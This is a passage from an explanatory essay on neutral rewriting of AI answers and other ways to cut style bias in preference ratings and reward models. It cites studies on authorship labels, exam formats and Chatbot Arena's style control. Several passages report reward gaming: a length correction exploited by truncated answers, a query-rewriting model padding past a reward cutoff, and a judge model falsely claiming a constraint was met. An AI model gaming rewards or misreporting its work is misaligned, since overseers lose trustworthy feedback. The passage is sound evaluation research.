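A label can change how people judge prose even when the words stay the same. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 pieces from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles, then asked 556 people in spring 2025 which of the two better matched the intended style.

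One group saw no information about the authors, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels. The researchers ran the same test on 13 LLM judges. The table shows how often each chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Both people and models chose GPT-4's text more often when it was labeled as human-written. Swapping the correct labels raised the rate by 13.7 points for people and 34.3 points for models.

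The human figure may partly reflect respect for Queneau, because the label named him as well as identifying the text as human. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar effect, but only with LLM judges. So the experiment shows that the full label influenced people, but not how much of that influence came from the word "human".

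People were less easily misled by the labels on at least one exercise with a rule they could check, which was to avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. People chose it 39% of the time when the labels were correct and 18% of the time when it was attributed to Queneau. Each group had about 30 people, so the drop may be partly chance, but it is the opposite of the usual preference for a human label. LLM judges chose GPT-4's version more often when it was attributed to Queneau, 64% of the time compared with 29%. GPT-4o Mini's output justified the choice with the false claim that the text left out the letter throughout.

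In another test, 14 LLM judges compared Queneau's versions with those of 14 different models and explained their choices. Swapping the labels made a judge switch to the other text in about a third of cases, and the explanations often changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words under the correct label and called them excessive when the label attributed them to a machine.

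Hiding the label removes this influence without changing the text. Sites such as Chatbot Arena already hide the models' names until a visitor has voted. It makes sense to hide them when raters compare neutral rewrites too, since a rater who knows which company's model wrote an answer can favour it in any style.

Hiding the source also has limits. Without labels, people still chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time, and that preference must have come from the texts. It needed no correction in this experiment, because people were supposed to judge style. But when raters judge which answer is true, hiding the author's name doesn't enable them to set style aside.

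### Handwritten essays retyped before marking

The closest precedent for neutral rewriting comes from school and university examinations. When some candidates type their essays and others write by hand, the examiners can have the handwritten ones typed up so that every essay has the same format. The wording stays the same as long as the typist keeps the spelling mistakes. A typist who corrects them changes the content being judged, as does a rewriter who changes 96 to 90 in an AI answer.

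Powers, Fowles and colleagues (1994) tested how an essay's format affects its score in *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?* College students wrote one essay by hand and another on a word processor. The researchers then had each handwritten essay typed and each typed essay copied by hand, and readers scored the different versions. This design separates the effect of format from differences in how well people write by hand and on a keyboard.

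The same essay tended to get a higher score in handwriting than in type, the opposite of the worry in the title. Readers may expect a typed essay to be more polished, and it can look like less work because type takes up less space. The gap shrank when the researchers adapted the readers' training to cover both formats.

In *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) typed up schoolchildren's essays and found the same preference for handwriting. Their second paper that year, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, reported that mistakes were more visible in print and that training could reduce the difference in scores.

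So the neutral-looking format had an effect of its own. Even when every essay is typed, the format might penalize some essays more than others. Suppose one essay has ten spelling mistakes and another has two, and that readers notice half of the mistakes in handwriting but all of them in type. In handwriting, they notice five mistakes in the first essay and one in the second. In type, they notice ten and two, so retyping both essays doubles the apparent gap between them from four mistakes to eight.

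That isn't necessarily an error. The typed version gives a more accurate count of spelling mistakes, which helps if the examiner is marking spelling but makes an irrelevant difference more obvious if the examiner is marking only the argument. Putting the essays in one format doesn't settle which differences should count.

Neutral rewriting avoids this problem because the rewriter corrects obvious spelling mistakes in both answers. But a plain format can expose other things. The wrong temperature in Answer A may be easier to notice without bold headings around it, which would help the rater. A rule that gives every claim its own short sentence could also suit some answers better than others. A list of separate facts loses almost nothing under that rule, while an argument in which each step depends on the one before may become disjointed. A rater could then prefer the list because the rewriting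 had made the argument harder to follow, even though both answers went through the same procedure.

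## When is presentation part of what makes an answer good?

Whether a rewriter should remove a feature depends on what the feature does for the user. Neutral rewriting treats style as a distraction from what an answer asserts, which is about right for the boiling-water question. But if a user asks for a limerick, rewriting it as two plain sentences removes what they asked for.

### Four roles of style

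Sometimes the user asks for a particular style. A plain rewrite of a poem, a wedding speech or a letter written in the voice of a Victorian butler can keep every assertion and still lose most of the value.

Style can also help the reader understand or act. Numbered steps let someone giving first aid look away and find their place again. A table lets a patient compare two treatments on the same side effect, and clear names and indentation make a program easier to fix.

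Other features show how confident or careful the writer was. "I'm fairly sure" and "I couldn't find this year's timetable" help the reader decide what to check.

Some features only make an answer look impressive. Answer A has a title and two bold labels, but readers don't need them to navigate two sentences. The same headings would be useful in a 20-page report, so any general rule about headings will be wrong in some cases.

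### The informed-user test

One way to tell these roles apart is to ask whether a user who already knew the answer was correct would still want the feature. If its only effect is to make the answer seem right, this user wouldn't need it.

The test works well for style that users request or that helps them. A best man who knows that every story in his speech is true still wants the jokes. Someone who knows that the first-aid instructions are right still wants the steps numbered, because they have to follow them. But a user who already knew the boiling point could do without Answer A's title or a phrase such as "as any expert will tell you".

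Expressions of confidence are harder to judge. "Roughly" in Answer B passes because it describes how precise the figure is. "I'm fairly sure" fails because someone who knows that a claim is right doesn't need the writer's opinion of it. But real users don't know whether the claim is right, and the phrase may be their best guide to whether they should check it. Signals of confidence therefore need the same calibration check as hedges.

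It's unclear whether warmth passes the test. Suppose a woman writes that her father died last week and asks how to close his bank account. Two replies give the same correct steps, but one opens with two sentences of sympathy. Some people in her position would want those sentences even if they knew the steps were right. Others would find condolences from a computer program hollow. The test also assumes the answer is correct, but one worry about warmth is that it could make a grieving person less likely to question a wrong answer. The same sentence might both comfort her and make her less critical, and a rewriter can't remove one effect and keep the other.

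### Asking a rewriter to keep the voice

A specification could tell the rewriter to preserve the voice whenever the user has asked for one. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested how well models follow such an instruction. The material was 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts:

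- improve the story while preserving its meaning
- rewrite the story
- improve the story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone

Van Nuenen then compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style, including sentence length, contractions, commas and first-person pronouns.

Under the first prompt, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. Their rewrites used more varied vocabulary, longer words and more commas, and fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and small grammatical words. Leaving the word "improve" out of the prompt made little difference. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 on a scale where 0.8 conventionally counts as large, but 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction.

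The request for voice protected some features much better than others. On average, the model stopped removing contractions and clauses in which the narrator does or sees something. But the loss of first-person pronouns and grammatical words shrank by only about 10% to 15%. One measure of vocabulary variety still rose by 35%, compared with 53% under the first prompt. The narrators still looked back on events more and used fewer words like "because". Van Nuenen suggests that such a prompt is better at stopping a model from adding flourishes than from removing what was there.

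It didn't always stop the flourishes either. One narrator had contacted a stranger online who had a worrying username, and explained simply that they love to keep everyone around them happy. Claude's voice-preserving version added "Something inside me shifted" and turned this reason into a "deep, almost instinctive need". Van Nuenen takes the high embedding similarity between originals and rewrites, 0.84 to 0.90 on average, as confirmation that the models changed form and not content. The earlier tests of similarity measures showed that this is weak evidence, and in this story Claude gave the narrator a feeling they hadn't described.

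The experiment had no human readers, so it can't show which of these changes people would notice. None of the prompts asked for a neutral style, but a rewriter told to be neutral would probably flatten a voice more than a model told to keep it. Rewriting also made the stories more alike. Claude reduced the variation between them on 45 of 58 features. Two eulogies in different voices could therefore both come back sounding partly like Claude, leaving the rater less of each author's voice to compare. It is safer not to use the rewriter for creative and personal writing.

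### Layout and wording that help people understand

The best evidence that layout can help comes from health information. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) told 2,305 UK adults about the benefits and harms of either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older people. Half saw the information in a short table and half in prose. With the information still in front of them, they all answered 12 questions, such as how many children out of 100 had a ruptured eardrum after taking antibiotics.

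Readers of the table got 79.6% of the questions right, against 69.7% for readers of the prose. The advantage appeared at every level of education and skill with numbers. When participants saw the same material again about six weeks later, the gap was 12 percentage points. Without the material, readers of the table remembered only slightly more than readers of the prose.

The short specification given earlier turns everything into plain sentences, so it would replace the better format with the worse one. A rater might not notice the loss. People found the table somewhat more engaging, but Brick and colleagues detected no difference in how well informed they felt or how much they trusted the information.

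Tables don't always help. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, includes three comparisons of tables with text. In one, also about ear infections, 85% of readers answered correctly with a table and 72% with text. In the other two, about prostate and breast cancer, readers did as well with text as with a table. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, another review, describes a small trial in which adding a summary table to a research review raised the share of correct answers about one risk from 44% to 93%. But adding a summary isn't quite the same as changing the layout, and two other studies in the review found no significant difference between formats.

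Presentation can also affect what people do. *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels* covers a study in which parents measured doses of medicine. Parents who had only text measured more than double the correct dose more often than those who also had pictograms. In another study, 76.9% of patients with a redesigned label used their medicines properly at first, compared with 70.1% of the others. The redesign helped English speakers but not Spanish speakers, and it didn't improve adherence overall.

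Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested plain wording, which neutral rewriting is supposed to provide, on a larger scale. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, they randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. Simplified texts raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 14.6 points for biomedical articles.

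A plain rewrite may help raters understand difficult answers, but part of this gain may depend on changing the content, which a neutral rewriter must not do. Gemini added short definitions, for example that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs. It also changed at least one claim in the passage with the largest gain, where correct answers to one question rose by 38 points. The original called a lung condition "increasingly recognized", which can be true without more people having it, but the simplified version described it as "becoming more common".

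Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers, even in literature and biology, where Guidroz and colleagues report no comparable gain in accuracy. Neutral rewriting could likewise make raters more confident in their verdicts without making those verdicts much better.

### Users who want different things

A feature that helps one reader may do nothing for another. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared machine-written summaries at three levels of complexity. Among readers who knew least about the topic, the simplest version scored much higher than the most complex for reading ease and understanding. For readers at the top two of five levels of familiarity, complexity made no significant difference. A rater who knows the subject may therefore see no value in a plain explanation that a beginner needs.

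If the prompt describes the reader, style becomes part of the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in features such as formality, conciseness and technicality. They then wrote four prompts, each making a different answer the most suitable one. For example, the formal, terse answer best suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and the casual, wordy one best suits a request to explain it to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

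The best of 24 reward models picked the intended answer out of four 49% of the time, versus 25% for guessing. A rater who saw only neutral rewrites might do no better than guess, because the rewriter would remove most of what distinguished the answers. But Zhou and Li used no human subjects, and models wrote both the prompts and the answers. They assumed that users differ in these ways and tested whether reward models can adapt.

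*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences among real users by comparing pairs of answers with similar meanings in three collections of preference data. Friendly answers won more often in one collection, and answers with figurative language won more often in another. In the third, answers with an authoritative tone were slightly less likely to win. The collections may also have differed in their questions and models, so the users' tastes aren't the only possible explanation.

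In a second study, ten people in the UK adjusted the style of a model's answers until they liked them. More agreeable people seemed to prefer a more authoritative tone, and more neurotic people a less authoritative one. Chevi and colleagues call the work preliminary. With so few people and only 162 usable choices, one or two unusual participants could produce a pattern like that.

These differences in taste don't all deserve the same protection. A beginner who wants simpler words would still want them after learning that the answer was correct, but someone who likes an authoritative tone because it sounds reliable might no longer care about the tone.

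### The case for rewriting anyway

Someone could accept all of this and still want every answer rewritten, arguing that raters can't tell useful presentation from impressive presentation. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports that view. In the study, 126 people solved maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Participants saw two plans for a question, chose the one they expected to help more, and then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. The researchers measured how quickly and accurately people solved the question with each plan, adjusting for differences in skill.

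The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia, only slightly better than chance. People also performed about equally well with the plan they had chosen and the one they had rejected. They liked shorter plans in both subjects and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. In maths, none of the measured surface features predicted which plan helped.

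Showing raters every useful feature may achieve little if they can't recognise what helps them. But the study gives more reason to distrust raters than to rewrite answers. Shorter plans helped in trivia, so equalising the lengths would have removed a useful difference. Many of the misjudgements also concerned content. For example, people preferred a plan to look for a director's "biggest box office hit" over a plan to look for his "major films", but the first plan led several of them to the wrong page. A faithful rewriter would have to keep that wording, because it determines what the user searches for.

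When every answer is rewritten, any loss of useful presentation affects every label. If the rewriter turns all tables into prose, none of the labels will reflect the value of a good table, and training on them won't encourage a model to produce one. The model could then include every risk of a treatment but list them in a paragraph that patients understand less well than a table.

A simple model compares the two kinds of error. Let the true difference in value between two answers be c + u, where c comes from content and u from useful presentation. A rater who sees the originals responds to c + ku + m. Here k is the share of the useful part that the rater recognises, and m is the effect of features that only impress. A rater who sees perfect neutral rewrites responds to c alone. If u and m are unrelated and neither favours one answer on average, the average squared errors are

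originals: (1 − k)²U + M

neutral rewrites: U

where U and M are the averages of u² and m². Rewriting gives the smaller error when

M > k(2 − k)U

Rewriting helps a rater who recognises all useful presentation (k = 1) only if M is larger than U. For a rater who recognises a fifth of it (k = 0.2), M has to exceed only 0.36U. Distrust of raters is therefore a good reason to rewrite more, but whether to rewrite still depends on the task, because U is close to zero for a question about the boiling point of water and makes up most of the value of a poem.

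Balepur and colleagues favour learning from how well people perform when they use an answer, but they warn that optimising only for what helps could become paternalistic. Users' preferences still matter, and people may not read a useful plan they dislike.

### Which features to rewrite in which tasks

Trials support keeping some tables of risks and dosing diagrams, but most of the other choices below are matters of judgement. "Keep" means the rewriter edits the surrounding text and carries the feature over unchanged. "Leave alone" means the rater sees that part exactly as the model wrote it.

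| Task | Rewrite | Keep | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual question | Headings, decorative bold type, tone, spelling | Figures, reasons, hedges | Nothing |
| Comparing treatments or other options | Tone, introductions, decorative bold type | Tables, units, the order of options | Charts |
| Emergency or dosing instructions | Greetings, praise, asides | Step numbers, order, warnings, units | Diagrams and pictograms |
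| Explanation for a stated audience | Emojis, decorative headings | Reading level, definitions, examples | Any style the user specified |
| Legal or research analysis | Grand wording, repetition | Exceptions, qualifications, useful headings, and the length they require | Quotations and citations |
| Computer code | The message around the code | Warnings about what the code does | The code, including its names, comments and layout |
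| Poem, speech, or letter in a given voice | The message around the piece | Nothing separately | The whole piece |
| Editing someone's personal story | The message around the story | Any explanation of the edits | The edited story |
| Practical question from someone who is grieving | A separate copy of the practical steps, for checking accuracy | Every step and deadline in that copy | The full reply, for judging its manner |

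## How does rewriting compare with telling raters to ignore style or correcting for it afterwards?

The easiest way to deal with style is to tell raters to ignore it, which also leaves the answers unchanged. But raters have to notice that style is influencing them before they can discount it, and then they have to guess how much to discount. Someone who finds Answer A convincing may not realise that the bold type is part of the reason.

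### An instruction to ignore style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, told LLM judges in every prompt not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style or informal English. They wrote 60 good answers in standard academic English, 20 each for maths, programming and essay questions, then restyled each one in three ways, for 240 answers in total. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models that newer ones have since overtaken, each graded all 240 from 1 to 10.

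Both judges still penalised the restyled essays. The table shows the average number of points lost.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In maths and programming, only one of the twelve penalties was significant, a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen graded maths answers with non-native phrasing. The largest penalty reported for programming was 0.15 points.

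Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt are not enough to prevent this bias. That seems right for essays, but every run included the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced a larger penalty or had no effect. The researchers also report no check that the restyled essays argued as well as the originals. Putting "2x = 8, so x = 4" into slang doesn't change the reasoning, but an essay's argument depends more on its wording, so some of the penalty may be for lost precision.

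The experiment tested models, and people may respond differently to the same instruction. In the studies of retyped exam essays, training reduced readers' preference for handwriting, but training involves more than a line of instructions.

The published average and effect size imply that Llama took exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 informal essays. Anyone who knew which essays were informal could have come close to the original grades by adding two points to each. Statistical correction works similarly, except that researchers have to estimate the size of the adjustment from the votes.

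### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains how the research group behind Chatbot Arena began correcting the site's rankings in 2024. Style control takes the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, with each model's strength written as β, and adds four features of the answers, which are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

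Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is a coefficient for how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The method fits all the strengths (β) and coefficients to the votes at once. If longer answers tend to win, the length coefficient is positive, and a model that usually writes long answers gets a lower β for the same record of wins. The method can separate the effect of length from the model's strength because the difference in length between its answers and its rivals' varies.

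The difference in each feature is measured relative to its total:

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, this gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, 20/60, or about 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but readers would hardly notice the first, while the second makes one answer twice as long as the other. The formula is cruder for features that one answer lacks. Answer A has bold type and Answer B has none, so z is 1 whether A has one bold word or forty.

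LMSYS puts these ratios on a common scale before fitting, so the 0.33 doesn't multiply the length coefficient directly. The table shows the coefficients estimated with different sets of features.

| Feature | All four features | Without length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

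If the common scale is the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model's answer with the same formatting.

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so part of the apparent effect of lists was due to length. Part of the apparent effect of length may likewise be due to content. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The formula has no term for the quality of an explanation, so the length coefficient can include some of the effect of that quality.

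The top model kept its place after the correction, but some others moved a long way. Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The site's operator, now called Arena, later added two more features, the number of emojis and the answer's tone. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The rankings shifted again, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling and Claude 3.7 rising. The original four features had therefore missed some of the association between style and winning.

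Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena (2025), the same company under its earlier name, found that the style coefficients were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style had different effects in search, so the company made the ordinary formula the default for that ranking again in August 2025. In May 2026, it added two terms for biases in a new source of votes, one of them towards the answer on the left.

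### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the same idea to an LLM judge. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The researchers fitted a formula to these comparisons, with terms for the model, the instruction and the difference in length. They then set the length term to zero to calculate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

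In these older results, the correction made win rates less sensitive to answer length. When GPT-4 Turbo was compared with its own standard answers, it won 22.9% of the time when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to be detailed. After correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena had no style control at the time, so the closer match may mean only that the judge's preference for length had moved closer to the voters'.

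The formula estimated a separate length effect for each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval didn't check for them. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, its win rate at equal length has to be extrapolated.

The correction could also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Without the correction, the win rate was 3.7%, which was fair for such answers. The correction raised it to 25.9% by treating the losses as an effect of length, and a safeguard lowered this only to 12.2%.

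### Features that nobody listed

Style control would miss the typing error and the casual wording, two of the most obvious differences between the boiling-water answers. The operators could add a term for each, but only after someone has thought of the feature and found a way to count it.

A rewriter can change spelling, tone and word choice in one pass, including habits nobody has named, but it leaves cues tied to content, such as the unhedged "96 °C". An instruction to ignore style applies to every feature, but raters can follow it only for the features they notice.

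### Good style and good content

Suppose a 200-token answer beats a 100-token one, and neither has any formatting. The extra 100 tokens might explain an exception that changes the advice, or they might repeat the question. The formula makes the same adjustment for length either way, because its inputs are the same. A good rewriter would keep the exception and cut the repetition. A rater told to ignore style can also tell the difference, if they read closely enough.

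Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks models by users' votes and corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but adds that a factor missing from the formula could explain the pattern. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th.

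That version is slow because it reasons more before answering, and in Scale AI's own data, extended thinking helped Claude models on harder prompts. The correction may therefore have removed credit for better answers along with any credit for the delay.

Researchers can reduce this confusion by changing a feature themselves, as they did in the experiment with lawyers by reversing which document was longer. Rewriting has the same advantage, but only if the rewriter doesn't change the content.

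### Single labels and averages

If two equally strong models are compared in 1,000 votes, and style adds 0.4 to one model's log-odds of winning each vote, that model should win about 600 votes instead of 500. Style control can account for the 100 extra wins, but it can't identify which votes they were, and it leaves each vote's label unchanged.

Rewriting and instructions both act before the rater chooses, so they can change an individual label, while a later correction can't. This doesn't matter for a ranking, which depends only on the totals. It matters more for preference data, where each label is a training example, although developers can build a similar correction into the training of a reward model. Researchers can apply a correction to votes from years ago, but they would have to collect new votes to use rewriting or instructions.

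### What each comparison costs

An instruction takes raters a few seconds to read. Style control adds almost no work per vote, since a program can count the tokens and headings, and LMArena has released its ranking code for free.

However, the correction needs many votes. For features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a coefficient is at best about 2/√n after n votes. With 300 votes, a length coefficient of 0.249 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.47. The coefficient for bold type, 0.019, would need about 44,000 votes to reach twice its standard error. Chatbot Arena can collect that many votes, but a study with a few dozen expert raters can't.

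Rewriting doesn't require estimating a coefficient, so it can be used on a single pair, but each pair costs money to rewrite. At the price Reber and colleagues paid to rewrite film reviews, rewriting two short texts costs about a quarter of a cent. If a person paid $30 an hour then spends two minutes comparing each rewrite with its original, checking adds $2 to every comparison. An automatic check would be cheaper, but it could miss an error that the rewriter silently corrected.

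### Leaving the answers intact or changing them

With style control, raters judge exactly what the models wrote, and anyone who disagrees with the list of features can refit the formula with a different list. But the method assumes that a feature's association with winning reflects the effect of style. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of that association more precise without making the assumption more likely to be true.

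Rewriting changes the style directly, so it doesn't depend on that association. If a rewriter removes the headings and changes nothing else, a systematic difference in raters' choices must come from the headings. But if the rewriter also silently corrects an error, no later calculation can recover the rater's opinion of the original.

A site with plenty of votes could combine rewriting with correcting for style afterwards. It could rewrite a random sample of answers, compare votes on the rewrites with votes on the originals, and use the difference to set the style coefficients for everything else. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and markdown for a similar reason. People would need to check only the sampled rewrites, though any error they missed would affect the correction to every other vote.

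## Which version of the answer should a reward model learn from?

Suppose a rater compares the neutral rewrites of the two boiling-water answers, looks up the temperature and chooses B. The researchers can attach this preference label to the original answers or to the rewrites. If they use the rewrites, they must also decide whether to rewrite every answer that the reward model scores later.

| Where the label goes | What the reward model learns from | What it scores later |
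|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Answers as the models wrote them | Answers as the models write them |
| Rewritten pair | Neutral rewrites | Answers as the models write them |
| Rewritten pair, with later answers rewritten too | Neutral rewrites | Neutral rewrites |

No published work seems to have trained a reward model in any of these three ways using labels that people gave to neutral rewrites. The closest experiments changed only the losing answers, deleted formatted answers, or added paraphrases to data that people had labelled in its original form.

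### Labelling the original pair

If the reward model learns from the original answers, it learns to score "roughly 90, it varies a bit with teh weather" above the answer that has a title and gives 96 °C. This option requires the least rewriting, because the researchers rewrite only the answers that raters compare. It also trains the reward model on the kind of text it will have to score.

The rater never saw the headings, but the reward model can still learn to favour them. Suppose more accurate models use more headings, so that when only one answer has them, its content is better 60% of the time. A rater who judges content perfectly will choose that answer 60% of the time. A reward model that can't determine whether 90 or 96 is right can then predict the rater's choice better than chance by favouring headings. But once developers train another model to score highly on this reward model,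 that model can add headings without becoming more accurate, and headings stop being a useful sign of better content.

With this option, a silent correction in the rewrite can create a false example in which 96 beats 90. An added reason or a dropped hedge can also leave the original text with a label that doesn't match it. Labelling the originals therefore depends heavily on checking the rewrites claim by claim.

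Ordinary preference data already contains imbalances in style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer had a structured format such as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. Neutral rewriting should remove the part of that imbalance that comes from raters' taste, but it should leave any part that exists because lists accompany better content.

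To measure such biases, the researchers had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature of an answer (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and then reverse the change in a second rewrite, following Reber and colleagues' round-trip method. People compared 100 of the resulting pairs for each feature. Because both texts in each pair were rewrites, these comparisons are the closest existing human labels to those discussed here, but the researchers used them only to test reward models.

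To make training data, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. In the boiling-water pair, for example, Answer B would stay the same and Answer A would become long-winded. Training on these pairs reduced the share of test pairs on which reward models disagreed with most people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

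Nearly all the improvement in agreement between reward models and people came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The added feature is always in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise it instead of ignoring it. The original reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, so penalising lists moved them away from people's preferences.

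Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar overcorrection in several recent reward models. The models' developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness, but the models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Labels from neutral rewrites don't deliberately penalise any style, so they should be less likely to cause this.

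More data may also help. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million answer pairs based on votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Early in training, a model identified the answer with more votes 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed roughly stable while the second gradually rose. A small set of neutral labels might not overcome that early reliance on length, although length should be a weaker clue in those labels.

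### Labelling the rewritten pair

If the reward model is trained on the labelled rewrites, it learns to score "At 3,000 metres, water boils at roughly 90 °C" above an equally plain sentence with 96 °C instead. Neither rewrite contains headings, bold type or typing errors, so the label provides no information about those features.

Silent correction also harms the reward model less here, because the model is never trained on the 96 and the label still matches the text the rater read.

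When the reward model scores an answer with headings, it may favour them even though it has no labels showing how much people value headings. Developers often build reward models from chat models, which may already associate tidy formatting with good answers.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, came closest to testing this. They deleted training pairs that contained bold type or lists, then tested the resulting reward model on pairs that differed only in format. It chose the version with bold type 57.5% of the time and the version with a list 51.0%. With 200 test pairs per format, the bold result is barely distinguishable from an even split. In another experiment, a model trained after similar deletions chose bold 49.0% of the time and lists 52.5%. Any remaining preference may therefore be small. Even so, a chat model trained with the first reward model used more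 bold type and lists than before.

Rewriting has a clear advantage over deletion because it keeps the pairs that deletion removes. In the second experiment, deletion removed 57% of the pairs. A reward model trained on the rest was 64.4% accurate on difficult chat questions, compared with 71.4% for one trained on all the pairs.

A reward model with little experience of formatting is also easy to bias. Zhang and colleagues added pairs in which the formatted version always won, making up 0.7% of the training data (at most about 500 pairs). List pairs raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%, and bold pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. The two texts in each added pair differed only in format, so format was all the reward model could learn from them. The same number of ordinary pairs would probably have less effect, but developers who mix neutral rewrites with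 a little conventional preference data could still bring back the bias.

Unfamiliar formats can also cause reward models to make mistakes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on answers changed in 28 ways meant to preserve their meaning or ranking. In RewardBench's maths questions, correct answers always have the final result in a box, while wrong answers have it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping these formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Those reward models had been trained on styled text, and one trained only on plain rewrites might do even worse with boxed results or tables.

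### Rewriting every later answer as well

The third option avoids unfamiliar formats because the reward model's input is always neutral text. If the rewriter is faithful, Answer A gets the same score with or without its title and bold labels.

Silent correction interferes with the answering model's training. Suppose the model writes 96 °C and the rewriter changes it to 90. The reward model gives the corrected answer a high score, so training doesn't push the answering model towards the right figure. Users will read the model's original answer, including the 96. The same applies to missing units, muddled sentences and anything else the rewriter repairs.

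*CoRe* (2026) describes a comparable problem in a model that rewrites video-search queries. The researchers cut each query to a maximum length before calculating its reward, so text beyond the limit had no effect on the reward. The model learned to add clauses covering several possible meanings, and the rewards did not reflect that more of its queries exceeded the limit.

Rewriting every answer also adds a cost throughout training. At the price Reber and colleagues paid to rewrite film reviews, one rewrite costs about an eighth of a cent. Rewriting the 295,000 answers that Zhang and colleagues' reward models scored in one training experiment would therefore cost about $350. Chat answers are often longer than those reviews, so the cost could be several times higher. Training would also slow down, because the rewriter has to write out each answer before the reward model can score it.

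Having people check that many rewrites would cost far more, $295,000 at two minutes per rewrite and $30 an hour. Developers would probably check only a sample, and the answering model could learn to exploit errors in the rewrites they didn't check.

### Training on both versions

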